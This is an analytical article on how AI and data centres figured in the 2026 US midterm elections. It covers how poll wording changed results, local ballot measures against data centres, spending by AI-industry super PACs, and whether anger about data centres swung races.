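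An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot helps explain the difference. Just before the election, the firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Giving people this easy way to say no lowered the share who said data centres had influenced their vote by 24 points, to 33%.

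| What pollsters asked about AI or data centres | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions influence your vote? | TrueDot, first half | 57% a lot or some |
| How big a factor were they in your vote? | NBC exit poll | 56% crucial or major |
| Did candidates' positions influence you at all? | TrueDot, second half | 33% yes |
| How important were they to your vote? | AP Voter Poll | About 25% crucial |
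| What was the most important issue in your vote? | TrueDot | 3% |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | NBC, October | 3% |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal | 1% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low figure. But NBC also found 3%, so the wording mattered much more than the sponsor.

Other issues mattered more to voters than AI. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. In a poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' report on how demographic groups voted, *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

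Voters who must choose one issue may pick the cost of living partly because of data centres. When TrueDot asked respondents what worried them most about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harms from AI. The low rankings may therefore understate opposition to data centres, but this does not help groups that fear superintelligence, whose concern is a small part of an issue that few voters put first.

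When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. PauseAI organises constituents because lawmakers can safely ignore such a wish if almost nobody votes on it.

### Voting against a building

When people could vote directly on data centres, they were determined to stop them. In February the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre development. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart in the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

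The restrictive side lost only one of November's 47 local measures, and its median share of the vote was about 77%. Ballotpedia, which Mills cites, counted 41 measures but found the same single loss. These results are better evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences, though some measures were only advisory.

Wording mattered here too. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it did not. The restrictive side did worst on rules about procedure. Its only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Voters seem more willing to block a project than to create a process for reviewing one, so campaigners who want licences and audits may find it harder to win support.

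The 47 measures together attracted roughly 260,000 votes, a tiny fraction of the national total, and were held mostly where residents or councils had already decided that data centres were worth a vote. But exit polls suggest that opposition is widespread. In both the NBC and CBS polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. CBS found majorities opposed among Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%).

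### Two networks of AI money

The AI industry and its critics both tried to influence the election through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

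The biggest fight between Public First and Leading the Future was over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

An Intercept analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), attributed $21.3 million of the two networks' $50.7 million in primary spending to that contest. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

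Counting wins is therefore a poor way to measure their influence. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive races. The table shows AI spending in some of the closer contests, using figures from Sataua and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

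| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a pro-data-centre group | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Don Davis (D) |
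| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

No Democrat in the table lost, whichever network was spending. Party explains these results much better than AI money does. The two networks opposed each other directly in New York's primary and in Florida, and Public First spent more in both races and lost both. Two races are far too few to show that its message was unpopular, and Graham's defeat does not show that Leading the Future's message was unpopular either.

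Campaign money can also influence lawmakers without changing an election result. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A senator who expects an $8 million campaign against her may drop a bill before any money is spent. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, so it can still make that threat. But fewer lawmakers may fear it after November.

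### Did data centres decide the election?

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. For example, Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott in Texas after promising to halt approvals. Another candidate, Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

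But Democrats did well almost everywhere. They gained at least seven Senate seats and five governorships, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). With a national swing that large, many candidates who attacked data centres would have won without raising the issue.

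Most voters who opposed data centres chose Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is weak evidence that the issue decided their votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so party mattered more than data centres to most of them.

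A small minority could still decide a close race. Andrews won in South Carolina by 4.4 points. If 3% of voters there put data centres first, the same share as nationally, nearly three-quarters of that group would have had to switch from Graham to Andrews to account for her margin. That is possible but unlikely, since many of them were probably already Democrats.

Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, which is some evidence against a large effect. The magazine suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because Republicans had turned against them too. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to raise the subject. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same voters through the campaign, or compare similar districts where only some candidates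 ran such advertisements.

Climate Power, an environmental group, published a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants politicians to believe this, but the result is plausible after a campaign in which Trump kept praising data centres. The poll shows which party voters preferred on the issue, but it did not measure how many of them chose a candidate because of it.

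### What politicians did about it

Candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and data centres were by far the most common subject, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

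Some Republicans opposed data centers just as strongly. Chuck Gray won his party's primary for Wyoming's House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally, ran advertisements against his Democratic opponent for governor, calling him "data center David Crowley".

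This is good evidence that politicians respond to visible public anger about AI, but weaker evidence that they will respond to polls on superintelligence. A governor can stop issuing data centre permits within a week, and voters can see that nothing has been built. Voters would find it much harder to tell whether a limit on training had done anything. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a convenient proxy for bigger arguments about the future. Politicians can satisfy many voters by acting on data centres without regulating frontier models.

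Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought Democrats or Republicans had an advantage on AI, so either party could try to win votes by promising strict rules for frontier developers. For now, though, one more advertisement about electricity bills would probably help a candidate more than one about those rules.
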